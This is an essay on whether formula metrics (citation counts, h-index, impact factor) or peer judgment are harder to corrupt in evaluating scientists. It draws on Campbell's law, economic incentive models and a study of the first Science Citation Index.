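# Are formula metrics or discretionary judgment harder to corrupt? Evidence from the evaluation of science and from AI training

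## Formulas, judgment and what it means to corrupt them

Universities, funding agencies and governments have two main ways of choosing which scientists to hire, promote and fund. One is a formula metric, a score computed from recorded data by a fixed, published rule, such as a count of papers or citations. The other is discretionary judgment, a decision by people (usually other scientists) who may weigh the evidence as they see fit. Because careers and money depend on the result, some people try to manipulate it, and several countries have switched methods in the hope of making that harder. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice, because training a system means scoring its outputs, either by asking people or by running a fixed check.

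Suppose a chemist with six published papers applies for a permanent post at a university that sets a threshold, or minimum score, of 60 citations. Later papers have cited hers (listed them as references) 30, 12, 7, 5, 4 and 1 times, for a total of 59. She could reach the threshold without improving her research by citing one of her old papers in her next one, or by getting a citation from a friend as a favor or from a stranger for a fee.

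Now suppose the university ignores the count and asks three professors to read the six papers. The extra citation helps the chemist very little. But if one of the professors supervised her doctorate, and the other two will want that professor's vote for their own students next year, she may get the post with work that strangers would have rejected. A professor with a grudge could just as easily block a good candidate. Adding a citation works at every university with the same rule, but anyone with access to a citation database can find the added citation. The supervisor's vote helps her only with this committee, and on paper it looks like an honest opinion.

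### The instruments

A publication count is the number of papers a scientist has published, and a citation count is the number of times later papers cite them. In *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, the physicist Hirsch objected in 2005 that a publication count does not measure the importance of the papers, and that a few big hits with many coauthors can inflate a citation count. He proposed the h-index instead. A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h.

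The chemist's h-index is 4. An index of 5 requires five papers with at least 5 citations each, and her fifth most-cited paper has only 4. One more citation to that paper would raise her index to 5, while one more to the paper with 30 would leave it at 4. Going from 5 to 6 would then take seven more citations.

Hirsch thought that self-citations, an author's citations to their own earlier work, would distort h much less than the total citation count, because most of them go to papers too far from the cut-off to matter. He added that scientists trying to raise their h would target their papers with just under h citations. His argument therefore covers scientists who cite themselves out of habit, but not those who do it to raise their h. Hirsch also suggested, with "large error bars", that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university. He warned that a single number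 gives only a rough picture of a person, and that evaluators should remember this especially in decisions like tenure.

The journal impact factor scores journals, though evaluators sometimes treat it as a score for the people who publish in them. Clarivate, which computes it, defines it in the *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) as one year's citations to everything the journal published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. In one of the guide's examples, a journal with 10 articles and reviews and 10 citations scores 1.0, and falls to 0.8 when Clarivate removes two citations because of retractions. A journal with 1,015 articles and reviews loses four of its 4,810 citations and stays at 4.7. A few citations can therefore change a small journal's score substantially without changing a large journal's published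 score.

This formula depends on human judgment. Clarivate's staff decide which items are articles or reviews by looking at abstracts, length, references and other features, and the company accepts that "no single feature" determines the classification. Their decisions affect the result because citations to editorials and letters count in the numerator, while the editorials and letters themselves are left out of the denominator.

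Peer review is the judgment of scientific work by other researchers in the field. A panel is a group of these researchers who grade or rank candidates together, often using written reviews and, very likely, citation counts. Citation metrics in turn depend on judgment, because each citation records an author's decision about whom to mention. For this reason, Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025) write in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* that citation metrics "accumulate subjective decisions".

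### Campbell's law

The standard warning against formulas comes from Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to test whether social programs work. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more a society uses "any quantitative social indicator" to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called these "two laws", one about corruption of the indicator and the other about corruption of the activity it measures. The journal *Evaluation and Program Planning* reprinted the paper in 1979, so it is also cited as Campbell (1979).

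One of the original examples comes from police departments. Some jurisdictions judged them by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved it, and nobody had an independent list of complaints to check against. Campbell took a worse case from a 1966 book by Skolnick, in which the practice corrupted the justice system as well as the statistic. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of those confessions were false.

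In Texarkana, contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and the contractors' pay depended on how much the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. They defended themselves by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it.

The Vietnam example is the most useful for comparing formulas with judgment, because the formula was a reform. The American and South Vietnamese militaries had been issuing estimates of enemy casualties that were, in Campbell's words, "both unverifiable and unbelievably large". Officials replaced them with a stricter figure, the body count, which included only the dead the enemy left on the battlefield. Commanders then came under pressure to have bodies to count. Campbell blamed the My Lai massacre on this pressure, but his paper offers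 no evidence for this claim about one officer's motives. Loose estimates by interested parties had failed first, and the count that replaced them failed in a different and possibly deadlier way.

Campbell admitted that the evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". The best example may be his comparison of the vote count and the census in Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet Campbell trusted the census more. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On this account, the stakes attached to a number are a better guide to whether it has been corrupted than the precautions protecting it.

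Campbell's 1976 statement of his law covers only quantitative indicators. Some versions of the quotation suggest that he meant it to cover judgment as well. Wikipedia's *Campbell's law* (2013), as a blog copied it that July, inserts "(or even some qualitative indicator)", which is not in the 1976 statement.

Campbell did not trust judgment either. The same paper describes an administrator choosing whom to admit to a program by "his own incompetent and partisan judgement", and recommends far more use of lotteries. It also predicts that once opinion surveys start to affect local services, political organizations will campaign to steer the answers, with efforts "comparable to ballot-box stuffing". Votes and survey results are totals of individual judgments, but stakes can attract pressure even where there is no number to manipulate. Campbell's examples show indicators going wrong under pressure,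 but he did not compare them with judgment, so they leave open whether a panel under the same pressure would have done better.

Goodhart's law describes a correlation that stops holding, which can happen without any cheating, while Campbell's law, often treated as the same idea, describes people with a stake who corrupt the number and the work behind it. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing in 1975 about central banks that tried to steer by the money supply: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. In his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line". The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, according to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary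 entry on open scholarship.

### Error, gaming, favoritism and capture

When a bad candidate wins, people tend to call the system corrupt. At least four different things could have happened.

A run of disappointing professors may be the result of honest error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the simplest case as M = G + noise, where G is what the evaluator cares about and M is what the evaluator can measure. Choosing the people with the highest M favors luck as well as quality. If quality and luck both follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate who scores two points above average will typically be only one point better than average. They point out that this happens with any inexact measure. A panel's grade is also inexact, so disappointing choices are not by themselves evidence that anyone cheated, whether a formula or a panel made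 them.

Gaming is raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. The chemist's extra citation and teaching the test in Texarkana are both examples. Manheim and Garrabrant classify Campbell's law as a case of gaming, in which people with their own goals act knowing what the evaluator will select for. The article *Campbell’s Law* likewise attributes the problem more to the strategic response of the people being evaluated than to the decision-makers.

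That leaves out the supervisor who sits on a panel judging a former student. Favoritism is when an evaluator rewards a candidate for a personal tie rather than for merit, and it can happen without the candidate doing anything. It is hard to prove, partly because a supervisor knows more about a former student than a stranger does. A vote for the student may reflect loyalty, better information, or quite possibly both.

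Capture means that a group or an authority gains lasting control over how evaluators decide. Unlike favoritism, which helps a particular candidate, capture outlasts the candidates and often the panel members, because the control lies with whoever appoints the panel. Formulas can be captured too, since people write the rules and decide which journals count.

The categories mix in practice. Goodhart notes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may hold back from intervening when they notice manipulation. A university that gains prestige from its professors' citations has a similar reason not to investigate how those citations were obtained.

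### Open rules and flexible judges

Defenders of formulas usually praise their transparency, and defenders of panels their ability to adapt. Both properties help the attacker as well.

When a scoring rule is published, an outsider can recompute the chemist's score and notice the odd citation. But the chemist can also work out exactly which paper to cite, and check afterwards that it worked. If a panel keeps its reasons private, it is harder to cheat but also harder to criticize the panel's decisions. Clarivate is partly open about how it polices impact factors. Users can see the article-level data behind a journal's score, and the guide lists the quantities that staff compare when they look for distortion, but not the cut-offs.

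A panel that notices a new trick can discount it immediately, but it can also change its criteria after reading the applications to suit a favorite. Campbell observed that administrators like to make exceptions even to rules they designed themselves. A formula allows no exceptions, which prevents favoritism but also blocks sensible corrections until somebody rewrites the rule. Attackers adapt in the meantime. Clarivate changed its tests for journal self-citation in 2020 because new citation networks had appeared that the old tests, built to catch extreme outliers, did not cover well.

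### Five questions

Asking whether a method is corruptible gets nowhere, since every method in use is. It helps more to ask:

1. Who can corrupt it? Any author can add a citation to their own work. Only someone with a line to the panel can bend a vote, and capture takes power over appointments or rules.
2. What does that cost? The price may be money, a favor owed or the risk of exposure, and it can change sharply from one step to the next, as it does with the h-index.
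3. Can the same trick be used again elsewhere? A weakness in a formula is a weakness everywhere the formula applies. A friendship with one professor is worth little at the next university, unless the same few professors sit on all the panels.
4. Who can see it? In Texarkana an outside evaluator uncovered the cheating, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union kept watch. Neither had a stake in high scores.
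5. What does repair take? Changing a formula may be quick and still fail. Soviet planners who judged nail factories by weight got the largest nails, and those who judged by number got the smallest. Clarivate withholds a distorted journal's impact factor for one year, accuses nobody and hears appeals. With a captured panel, the people who would have to order the repair may be the ones who captured it.

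These five questions don't measure whether a method picks good scientists. An honest lottery would do well on all five without considering the quality of the chemistry.

Most real systems mix formulas and judgment. Lim and colleagues collected 532 policies for promotion to professor from 121 countries. After weighting by each country's number of researchers, 92% of the policies used quantitative measures of research output and 77% used qualitative ones, so at least 69% used both. These figures describe written criteria, not how committees apply them. The balance varies with who writes the policy. In the richer countries of the Global North, 89% of universities' own policies included a qualitative measure of research, compared with 34% of national policies, of which the sample had only 24. In the Global South, the figure was 61% for both kinds of policy.

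How a system combines formulas and judgment matters as much as how much weight it gives each. If candidates must meet a citation threshold and then convince a panel, a cheat has to get past both, but so does an honest scientist with an unusual record. If the panel can waive the threshold, a cheat needs only a friend on the panel.

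## What economic models predict

Economists have mostly studied the choice between formulas and judges inside firms, where an employer wants good work and a worker wants pay. Their models show the conditions under which a formula works better than a judge, or the reverse, but they don't measure how much cheating there is in science. A very small model is enough to show most of these conditions.

### A small model with numbers

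A researcher divides effort between sound work, s, and padding, p. Padding is anything that raises the score but is worth nothing to anyone else, such as a needless self-citation or one result spread over three papers. The university sees only the score, s + kp, where k is how much a unit of padding adds compared with a unit of sound work. At k = 2, for example, padding adds twice as much. The university pays β for each point of the score. The researcher's disutility from effort is (s² + p²)/2, so each additional unit of either kind is more tiring than the last.

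The researcher chooses s and p to get the most out of pay minus effort:

β(s + kp) − (s² + p²)/2

One more unit of sound work earns the researcher β and costs s, so the researcher adds sound work until s = β. One more unit of padding earns βk and costs p, so the researcher pads until p = βk. Higher pay therefore increases both, but the ratio of padding to sound work stays at k.

The true value of the work is s. Pay only moves money from the university to the researcher, so the surplus (what the two gain between them) is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort:

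β − β²(1 + k²)/2

This reaches its maximum of 1/(2(1 + k²)) when β = 1/(1 + k²). With a perfect measure (k = 0), the maximum is 0.5.

Suppose the university replaces the formula with a professor who allocates the rewards. The professor sees s exactly and ignores padding, but gives a share φ of the rewards to favorites regardless of what they have done. If the full reward is 1 per unit of work, people receive only 1 − φ for working, so s = 1 − φ and p = 0. The surplus is (1 − φ) − (1 − φ)²/2 = (1 − φ²)/2. The professor and the formula produce the same surplus when φ = k/√(1 + k²).

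| k | Best β | Sound work | Padding | Surplus with the formula | φ at which the judge only ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

According to the table, a judge could give 40% of the rewards to friends and still beat a formula that rewards padding at half the rate of sound work. This probably understates the harm of favoritism, mainly because the model treats a favor as a gift of money, which makes the friend richer and nobody less productive. In hiring, a favorite keeps out somebody better, possibly for thirty years. Including the harm of appointing weaker people would lower every figure in the last column. The model also understates the harm of padding, because it counts the time researchers waste on it but not the time readers waste.

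So the numbers are illustrative, and φ should not be equated with quantities estimated from data. For instance, the connection premium that economists have estimated for Italian professorships is an increase in the probability of success, not a share of rewards.

The comparison also assumes that the university can tune β, but often it can't, because the value of a reward such as a permanent post is fixed. If β is stuck at 1, the surplus from the formula is (1 − k²)/2. At k = 0.5 that changes little, and the judge now ties with the formula at φ = 0.5. At k = 2 the researcher does one unit of sound work and two of padding, for a surplus of −1.5, and the university would do better to offer no reward at all. A formula that is easy to pad can still be useful if the reward attached to it is small, which fits Campbell's view that the stakes cause the damage.

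### Measures that miss part of the job

In the small model, padding doesn't reduce sound work, because effort on one doesn't make the other harder. Real people have to divide a limited working week among their tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies that situation, starting with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

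The paper proves that a fixed salary can be better, using the example of a builder remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot write courtesy or attention to detail into a contract. The proof assumes that a job done without care is worthless, however fast it is, and that an hour of care is as tiring as an hour of speed. It also assumes that the builder, like most people, enjoys working up to a point and will put in some hours without a bonus.

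A builder on a fixed wage doesn't mind how working hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put every hour into speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who is not afraid of risk.

How far this carries over to science depends mostly on how much scientists would work unpaid. A scientist who would do careful research out of curiosity resembles the builder, and a citation bonus could do real damage by redirecting that work, but a scientist who would do nothing without a reward has no such work to redirect. The all-or-nothing result also assumes that hours are perfectly interchangeable. With the same assumption in the small model (an effort cost of (s + p)²/2), the researcher does no padding when k is below 1 and only padding when k is above 1. Most people are probably somewhere in between.

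Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task without paying for it, by restricting the activities that compete with it. For example, a university could cap the number of papers a candidate may submit. They suggest splitting jobs as well, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest.

A formula can go wrong even when nobody pads the measure. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying for something other than what the employer wants generally fails to produce the best effort, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, give a version with explicit numbers. On some days effort raises both the measure and the real value of the work, on others it raises only the value,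 and on others a little effort raises the measure a lot. The worker knows which kind of day it is, but the employer doesn't. If μ is the effect of effort on the measure, with an average of 1, the best bonus is 1/(1 + the variance of μ).

This is the small model's result, with the variance of μ replacing k². A researcher who can tell which topics will attract citations, and works hard only on those, harms the formula as much as one who pads, though selecting topics this way would be much harder to call cheating.

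### Why employers adopt rules they know to be inefficient

There seems to be an easy remedy for the biased professor in the small model. If half the rewards go to friends, double the rewards, and the full amount gets through to people who work. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, show why this can backfire. Their supervisor cares about his own pay and also, to some positive or negative degree, about the pay of the worker he is assessing. The firm compares his report with its own rougher information and fines him for the difference. The amount by which he shades the report is then

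bias = (liking for the worker) × (weight of the report in the worker's pay) / (size of the fine)

If twice as much depends on the report, the bias doubles. The paper cites a 1987 study of Navy supervisors who adjusted their ratings to get the outcomes they wanted.

Suppose that in the small model the fraction of the reward going to favorites rises in proportion to the total reward, from 50% of a reward of 1 to 75% of a reward of 1.5. Raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 then reduces sound work from 0.5 to 0.375.

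When favoritism does harm, the firm can weaken the link between performance and pay, which gives the supervisor less to distort. It can also give more weight to things he cannot influence, such as seniority, than their accuracy justifies. Once the supervisor has reported, relying more on the report would lead to a better decision, but the firm has to refuse because a supervisor who expected the report to count for more would have distorted it more. In the extreme case, where workers don't mind risk, the firm sets pay entirely from its own information, even if that is less accurate, and uses the supervisor's report only to assign jobs.

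Prendergast and Topel mention two academic examples in a footnote. The economics department of a "major American university" gave tenure to junior faculty with six articles in refereed journals, one of them in a top-five journal, and gave little weight to what senior colleagues thought of the research. Another academic employer based pay raises solely on points for publishing in certain journals. Prendergast and Topel call these practices "alleged responses to earlier cases of favoritism". Two anonymous anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that some departments adopted formulas knowing the formulas were crude.

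In the paper's model, supervisors also enjoy power over their subordinates, so a firm can in effect sell them that power in exchange for lower pay. If the firm can charge the right price, it has no reason to weaken rewards and may even strengthen them. Weak rewards and rigid rules follow only when something interferes with this exchange, for example when supervisors are risk-averse.

This part applies poorly to universities. Workers in the model know about the possible bias when they accept the job, and their pay compensates them for it. A rejected applicant gets no compensation, and neither do the students and taxpayers who end up with the weaker scientist.

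Checking a judge's reports can also distort them. A supervisor who knows that the firm will compare a report with its own information moves the report toward what the firm probably already believes. Prendergast and Topel warn in a 1993 working paper that monitoring can create "yes men" in this way. If a ministry checked panel grades against citation counts, the panels might well move their grades toward those counts.

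Flattery is a kind of padding that can work on judges. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Ingratiation and favoritism in organizations*, model a worker who flatters a manager by reporting the same opinions as the manager's. A manager who sees through the flattery, and a firm that sees through the manager, can reduce the damage. The small model makes the generous assumption that its professor can't be fooled or flattered.

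### When a formula supports a judge and when it replaces one

In the main model of Baker and colleagues, the problem is instead that the employer can refuse to pay. The employer and the worker both see the quality of the work correctly, and there are no favorites. A court can enforce a bonus that depends on a number, because it can check the number, but it cannot enforce a promise to reward good work. For example, a university that has promised tenure for excellent research could save a salary by declaring that the research was not excellent.

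Once an employer breaks a promise, nobody will trust it again, so it pays a promised bonus only if the later profits from being trusted are worth more than the bonus. In one numerical example, an employer that discounts future profits at 5% per period can credibly promise the ideal bonus of 1. At 7% the most it can credibly promise is 0.89, and at 10% nobody would believe any promise.

If a formula works well on its own, an employer who breaks a promise to pay bonuses based on judgment can fall back on the formula and do nearly as well, even after losing everyone's trust. Workers therefore have less reason to believe the promise. As a result, a good but imperfect formula can prevent bonuses based on judgment even when they would have worked better. At a discount rate of 8%, such bonuses are possible only if the variance of μ is above about 0.92.

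A bad formula has the opposite effect. Even if it is so distorted that no employer could make money by relying on it alone, using it lightly alongside judgment makes the relationship somewhat more valuable. The employer then has more to lose by cheating, so larger promises become believable. At a discount rate of 9%, judgment fails on its own, and so does any formula with a variance above about 3.2, but the two together work until the variance reaches about 10.3.

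If universities behave like these employers, a crude publication count would help to keep tenure committees honest, and a much better one would tend to replace them. But the evidence for the model is thin, consisting of company histories that the economists picked because they fit. The best known is that of Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, which paid workers about half their earnings by the piece and the other half as a bonus based on their supervisors' opinion of them.

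The same paper suggests why tenure decisions go to committees. A candidate can cater to the tastes of one senior professor, but catering to several with different tastes is harder, especially if their names are secret. This works if the professors' biases are independent. Three professors who trade votes, like the ones judging the chemist, effectively act as one. Baker and colleagues leave outright favoritism for later work.

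They also analyze a compromise, in which the employer measures performance openly but decides afterwards how much each measure counts. Their example is a law firm that a business school case calls Bennett, Strang and Farris. Its pay committee looked at billable hours, fees and seniority, but refused to set fixed weights because it feared that partners would try to score well on the formula and neglect the firm's profits. The partners later complained that the system was not objective enough.

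### Hiding the weights

Keeping people uncertain about how they will be judged is an old idea. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know what the examination would cover. More recently, the magazine *U.S. News* published the weights in its law school ranking, including 40% for reputation and 25% for selectivity. Law schools cut full-time student numbers to raise their median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. The magazine eventually signaled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

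*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyzes when it helps an employer to keep incentives opaque. In the model, a worker can do two valuable tasks and finds one easier. The employer wants a balance of both but doesn't know which one is easier for the worker. If the employer publishes a formula that gives the tasks equal weight, the worker does only the easier one.

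Offering a choice of published formulas doesn't solve the problem. For example, to get balanced work from someone who finds teaching hard, the employer has to offer a formula that pays more for teaching. But that formula is even more attractive to people who find teaching easy, and they will choose it and only teach.

The alternative is to let a coin toss decide which task earns the higher rate, and to keep the result secret until the work is done. Someone who dislikes risk enough will then do some of both. In the simplest case, where the losing task earns nothing, effort on the easier task exceeds effort on the harder one by ln λ/(rβ), where λ is the difficulty of the harder task relative to the easier one, r is the person's dislike of risk and β is the pay rate for the winning task. If λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a person with r = 4 puts 0.23 into the easier task and 0.19 into the harder one, which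 is nearly equal. With r = 1 the figures are 0.31 and 0.12. Below r = 0.4 the person ignores the harder task despite the coin toss.

Hidden weights work by exposing people to risk they dislike, and in the model the employer has to pay them for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better if the employer already knows which task is easier, if people don't dislike risk enough, or if balanced effort across the tasks isn't worth much. Hidden weights are better when the two tasks are almost equally hard, when people strongly dislike risk and the measurements are precise, or when random errors in the measurements are small or nearly the same for both tasks.

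A young scientist with one chance at a permanent job is presumably very averse to risk, so hidden weights could change their behavior a lot. But universities are unlikely to raise salaries to compensate candidates for the uncertainty.

Hiding the weights also does nothing to prevent worthless padding. Both tasks in the model are useful, and the coin toss spreads effort between them. If a university kept secret whether it would use total citations or the h-index, a scientist could still buy citations that raised both.

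### Who sets the rule

Each of these models assumes that someone behaves well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer wants the best overall result and pays what the contract promises. In Prendergast and Topel's model, the supervisor may have favorites, but the firm above him has none and follows its own rules. In Baker and colleagues' model, the employer will break any promise when it is profitable, but it has no favorites, and an honest court enforces the formula.

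In Ederer and colleagues' model, the employer commits in advance to choosing the weights by a fair coin toss. They report that the scheme works at least as well if the employer picks the weights after seeing the results, because people expect a selfish employer to pick whichever formula costs less and so balance their work even more. This depends on the employer caring only about money. An employer who wanted to help a friend would pick the weights that suited the friend. Drawing the weights at random in public after the deadline would prevent candidates from knowing them in advance without letting anyone choose them.

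None of the four covers a case where the person who sets the rule has friends among the candidates, so they are little help in understanding capture. They also leave out a university that benefits from the padding itself, for instance because its ranking depends on citations. The small model can be extended to that case. If k = 2 and the university values a unit of padding half as much as a unit of sound work, it will set β at 0.4, twice the honest level. The researcher then does 0.4 units of sound work and 0.8 of padding, at an effort cost of 0.4, and the true surplus falls from 0.1 to zero. The surplus as the university measures it, with padding counted as an achievement, rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

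## The first citation index and the argument for metrics

People can't game a formula they don't know about, so comparing formulas with experts before any gaming starts shows how much accuracy could be lost to gaming. Researchers have been making such comparisons since the 1920s.

### Prediction without opponents

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts or statistical rules better predict what a person will do when both have the same information. In the earliest study Meehl found, which Recht (2025) describes in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected data on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois Parole Board. He scored each man by counting how many of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job, applied to him.

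Burgess expected men with ten or more points to keep to their parole. He was right about 86% of the men he expected to succeed and 51% of those he expected to fail. One prison psychiatrist was right about 85% and 30%, respectively, and another about 80% and 51%, although both could answer "uncertain" in difficult cases, an option Burgess's formula did not include.

Later studies mostly support this. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht, experts did substantially better in fewer than 6% of the studies.

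Recht argues that this is true almost by definition. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. The best forecast from the records alone gives each man a 30% chance, with an average squared error of 0.21. If an expert gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, but can't tell who is more likely to reoffend, the average squared error is 0.25. A formula that copies the past rate gives everyone 30%, which remains the best possible forecast as long as the future resembles the past.

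Gaming breaks that condition, and there was hardly any in these studies. The men in Burgess's data may have tried to impress the parole board, but they couldn't tailor their records to a formula he hadn't written yet. The psychiatrists presumably had no friends among the prisoners to favor, either. Suppose 100 men have high scores and 10 of them will reoffend. If another 20 men, 12 of whom will reoffend, get high scores by inventing a job, the rate among high scorers rises from 10% to about 18%, but the formula will still predict 10% for all of them.

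Parole also has an outcome that anyone can check later. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought experts were indispensable for open-ended ones. His claim covers whether a chemist will publish ten papers in five years, but it covers whether the papers will be good only if someone first agrees to measure quality with a number.

### A citation index with missing years

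In November 1963, Eugene Garfield's Institute for Scientific Information published the first Science Citation Index. Under each scientist's name, it listed the citations to that scientist's papers from articles published in 613 journals in 1961. Garfield designed the index mainly for finding literature, but universities quickly began using it to compare scientists. Some evaluators used a ruler to measure the length of each scientist's entry.

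The scientists who wrote those articles in 1961 had no citation totals to manipulate. They could have started citing strategically from 1964, but the 1960s are still about the closest science has come to a period when evaluators had the metric and candidates had not adapted to it.

*Measuring Science* (Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2024) used gaps in the index to find out how it affected careers. Garfield's team did not cover 1962 and 1963 at the time, and it left out many journals throughout the decade. If two scientists each published a paper in 1957, and articles in *Nature* cited one paper in 1961 and the other in 1962, a hiring committee using the index in 1969 would have found only the first citation. Modern databases contain both, so economists can now separate the citations that committees could look up from the ones they couldn't.

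If the index made no difference, the two kinds of citation should predict careers about equally well. Hager and colleagues tested this with staff lists from nearly all American universities in 1956 and 1969. They ranked scientists within their subject on a scale from 1 to 100, once by visible citations and once by invisible ones. They also ranked each scientist's department by citations to the scientist's colleagues, and controlled for how many papers each scientist published in each year and in each journal.

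The table gives their estimates of what went with a rank ten points higher in each kind of citation.

| Outcome | Average | Visible citations | Invisible citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's rank in 1969 | 50 | +2.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Left academia by 1969 | 69% | −3.4 percentage points | +1.0 |
| Moved to a higher-ranked department | 4.6% | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Promoted to full professor | 71% | +4.1 | −0.3 |
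| Held a National Science Foundation grant in 1969 | 6.8% | +1.3 | +0.1 |

The effect on grants is large, because 1.3 percentage points is 19% of the average. The result for moves is the least certain, because so few scientists moved up that the difference between visible and invisible citations could be chance (p = 0.078).

Citations from the indexed journals in years that the index missed predicted a scientist's department no better than other invisible citations did. This suggests that the result does not simply reflect the index covering better journals, whose citations would have counted for more anyway. The results also barely changed when Hager and colleagues compared only citations from years that the index covered, so the visible citations being more recent does not seem to explain them either.

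The index helped most when committees knew least about a scientist's work. Visible citations affected moves between departments more than 100 kilometers apart and moves into departments where nobody had cited the scientist before, but had no detectable effect on moves nearby or into departments where someone had.

The economists use the term "hidden stars" for highly cited scientists who worked in lower-ranked departments in 1956. These scientists gained more than equally cited scientists in top departments, partly because scientists in lower-ranked departments have more room to rise. But only 18% of the hidden stars had a doctorate from a top-ten department, compared with 38% of the other stars, so committees that went by pedigree would probably have missed many of them.

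Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger (2023) wrote in the abstract of a working paper that minorities did not benefit. In the published version, which should take precedence, they conclude that highly cited minority scientists benefited more than other highly cited scientists. The extra benefit is slight and appears only in the top tenth by citations, with a p-value of 0.051. They found no extra benefit for minority scientists on average. Their minority group combined women with Jewish, Hispanic and Asian scientists, all identified from their names.

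The index also gave rejected candidates evidence they could use to contest decisions. In 1973 Sharon Johnson sued the University of Pittsburgh's biochemistry department for sex discrimination, arguing that her papers had more citations than those of two men who had recently received tenure. Before 1963 she could not have made that argument, because no individual could have searched hundreds of thousands of articles for citations.

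The study ranks departments by citations, so it shows that highly cited people became more likely to work together, not that science improved. Committees also seem to have been partly replacing one count with another, rather than only replacing judgment with a count. Between 1956 and 1969, the link between citations and department rank grew 61% stronger, while the link between publication counts and department rank weakened by 46%. The gaps in the index that make the study possible were also unfair to scientists, who lost jobs and grants because their citations came in 1962.

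### Judgment as a private good

The 1960s evidence suggests that a central index can help good scientists whom committees don't know. Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023) go further in *In defense of quantitative metrics in researcher assessments*, arguing that most of the world's universities need one. They accept that a rich university can get excellent results by asking many respected researchers, including outsiders, to read a candidate's work. At other universities, the local professors may not know enough to judge it, and good outside reviewers are hard to recruit. Reviewers' time is scarce everywhere because journals already use so much of it.

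Their economic argument is that expert judgment is a private good. When a university pays for a careful assessment of one chemist, no other university can reuse that work to assess its own candidates. A central metric is closer to a public good, because other universities can use it at almost no cost once somebody has built it. Telling a poor university to stop using metrics therefore means telling it to pay for expert judgment it can't afford.

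Ioannidis and Maniadis also argue that judgment fails where institutions are corrupt, because a mediocre department may not want a colleague who is much better than its members. They offer no data on how many universities are like that, and say only that corruption is "probably highly prevalent worldwide". Nepotism in Italian professorships is a better-documented example. A corrupt committee can still ignore a metric, though this is harder when a ministry makes the number binding or when outsiders can see that the committee passed over a much stronger record. Ioannidis and Maniadis are counting partly on that publicity.

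They don't discuss a drawback of making a metric a public good. Sharing one metric makes measuring cheaper, but it also makes gaming more worthwhile, because the same trick then works everywhere the metric is used.

People also tend to use easily obtained numbers beyond their original purpose. Social Science Space's *research assessment scientometrics and qualitative v quantitative measures* (2024), a reply from the movement to reform research assessment, warns that metrics legitimate for comparing countries can "trickle down" into promotion criteria. Garfield's index had already gone from a search tool to a hiring tool within a few years.

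### Using metrics to catch gaming

When critics object that metrics can be gamed, Ioannidis and Maniadis propose more metrics. Their companion article, *Quantitative research assessment* (2023), compares good metrics to antivirus software and proposes an indicator for each common trick. For example, if a handful of authors supply more than half of a scientist's citations, they may be trading citations with each other. If a scientist's output jumps from the 20th percentile to the top 0.01% after they become a powerful administrator, colleagues are probably adding the new boss's name to their papers.

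The proposed test for the h-index divides total citations by h². The average is about 4, and a very low value suggests that somebody has aimed citations at the papers that raise h. An h of 20 requires at least 20 citations to each of 20 papers, and that minimum of 400 gives a ratio of 1. To reach the average ratio, a cheat would have to buy or solicit 1,600 citations, four times as many, though the extra 1,200 could all go to one paper.

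The ratio can also mislead, and it is nearly useless as a test when a record is as short as that of the chemist with 59 citations and an h-index of 4. Her ratio is 3.7, but a single honest citation to her fifth paper would raise her h-index to 5 and cut the ratio to 2.4.

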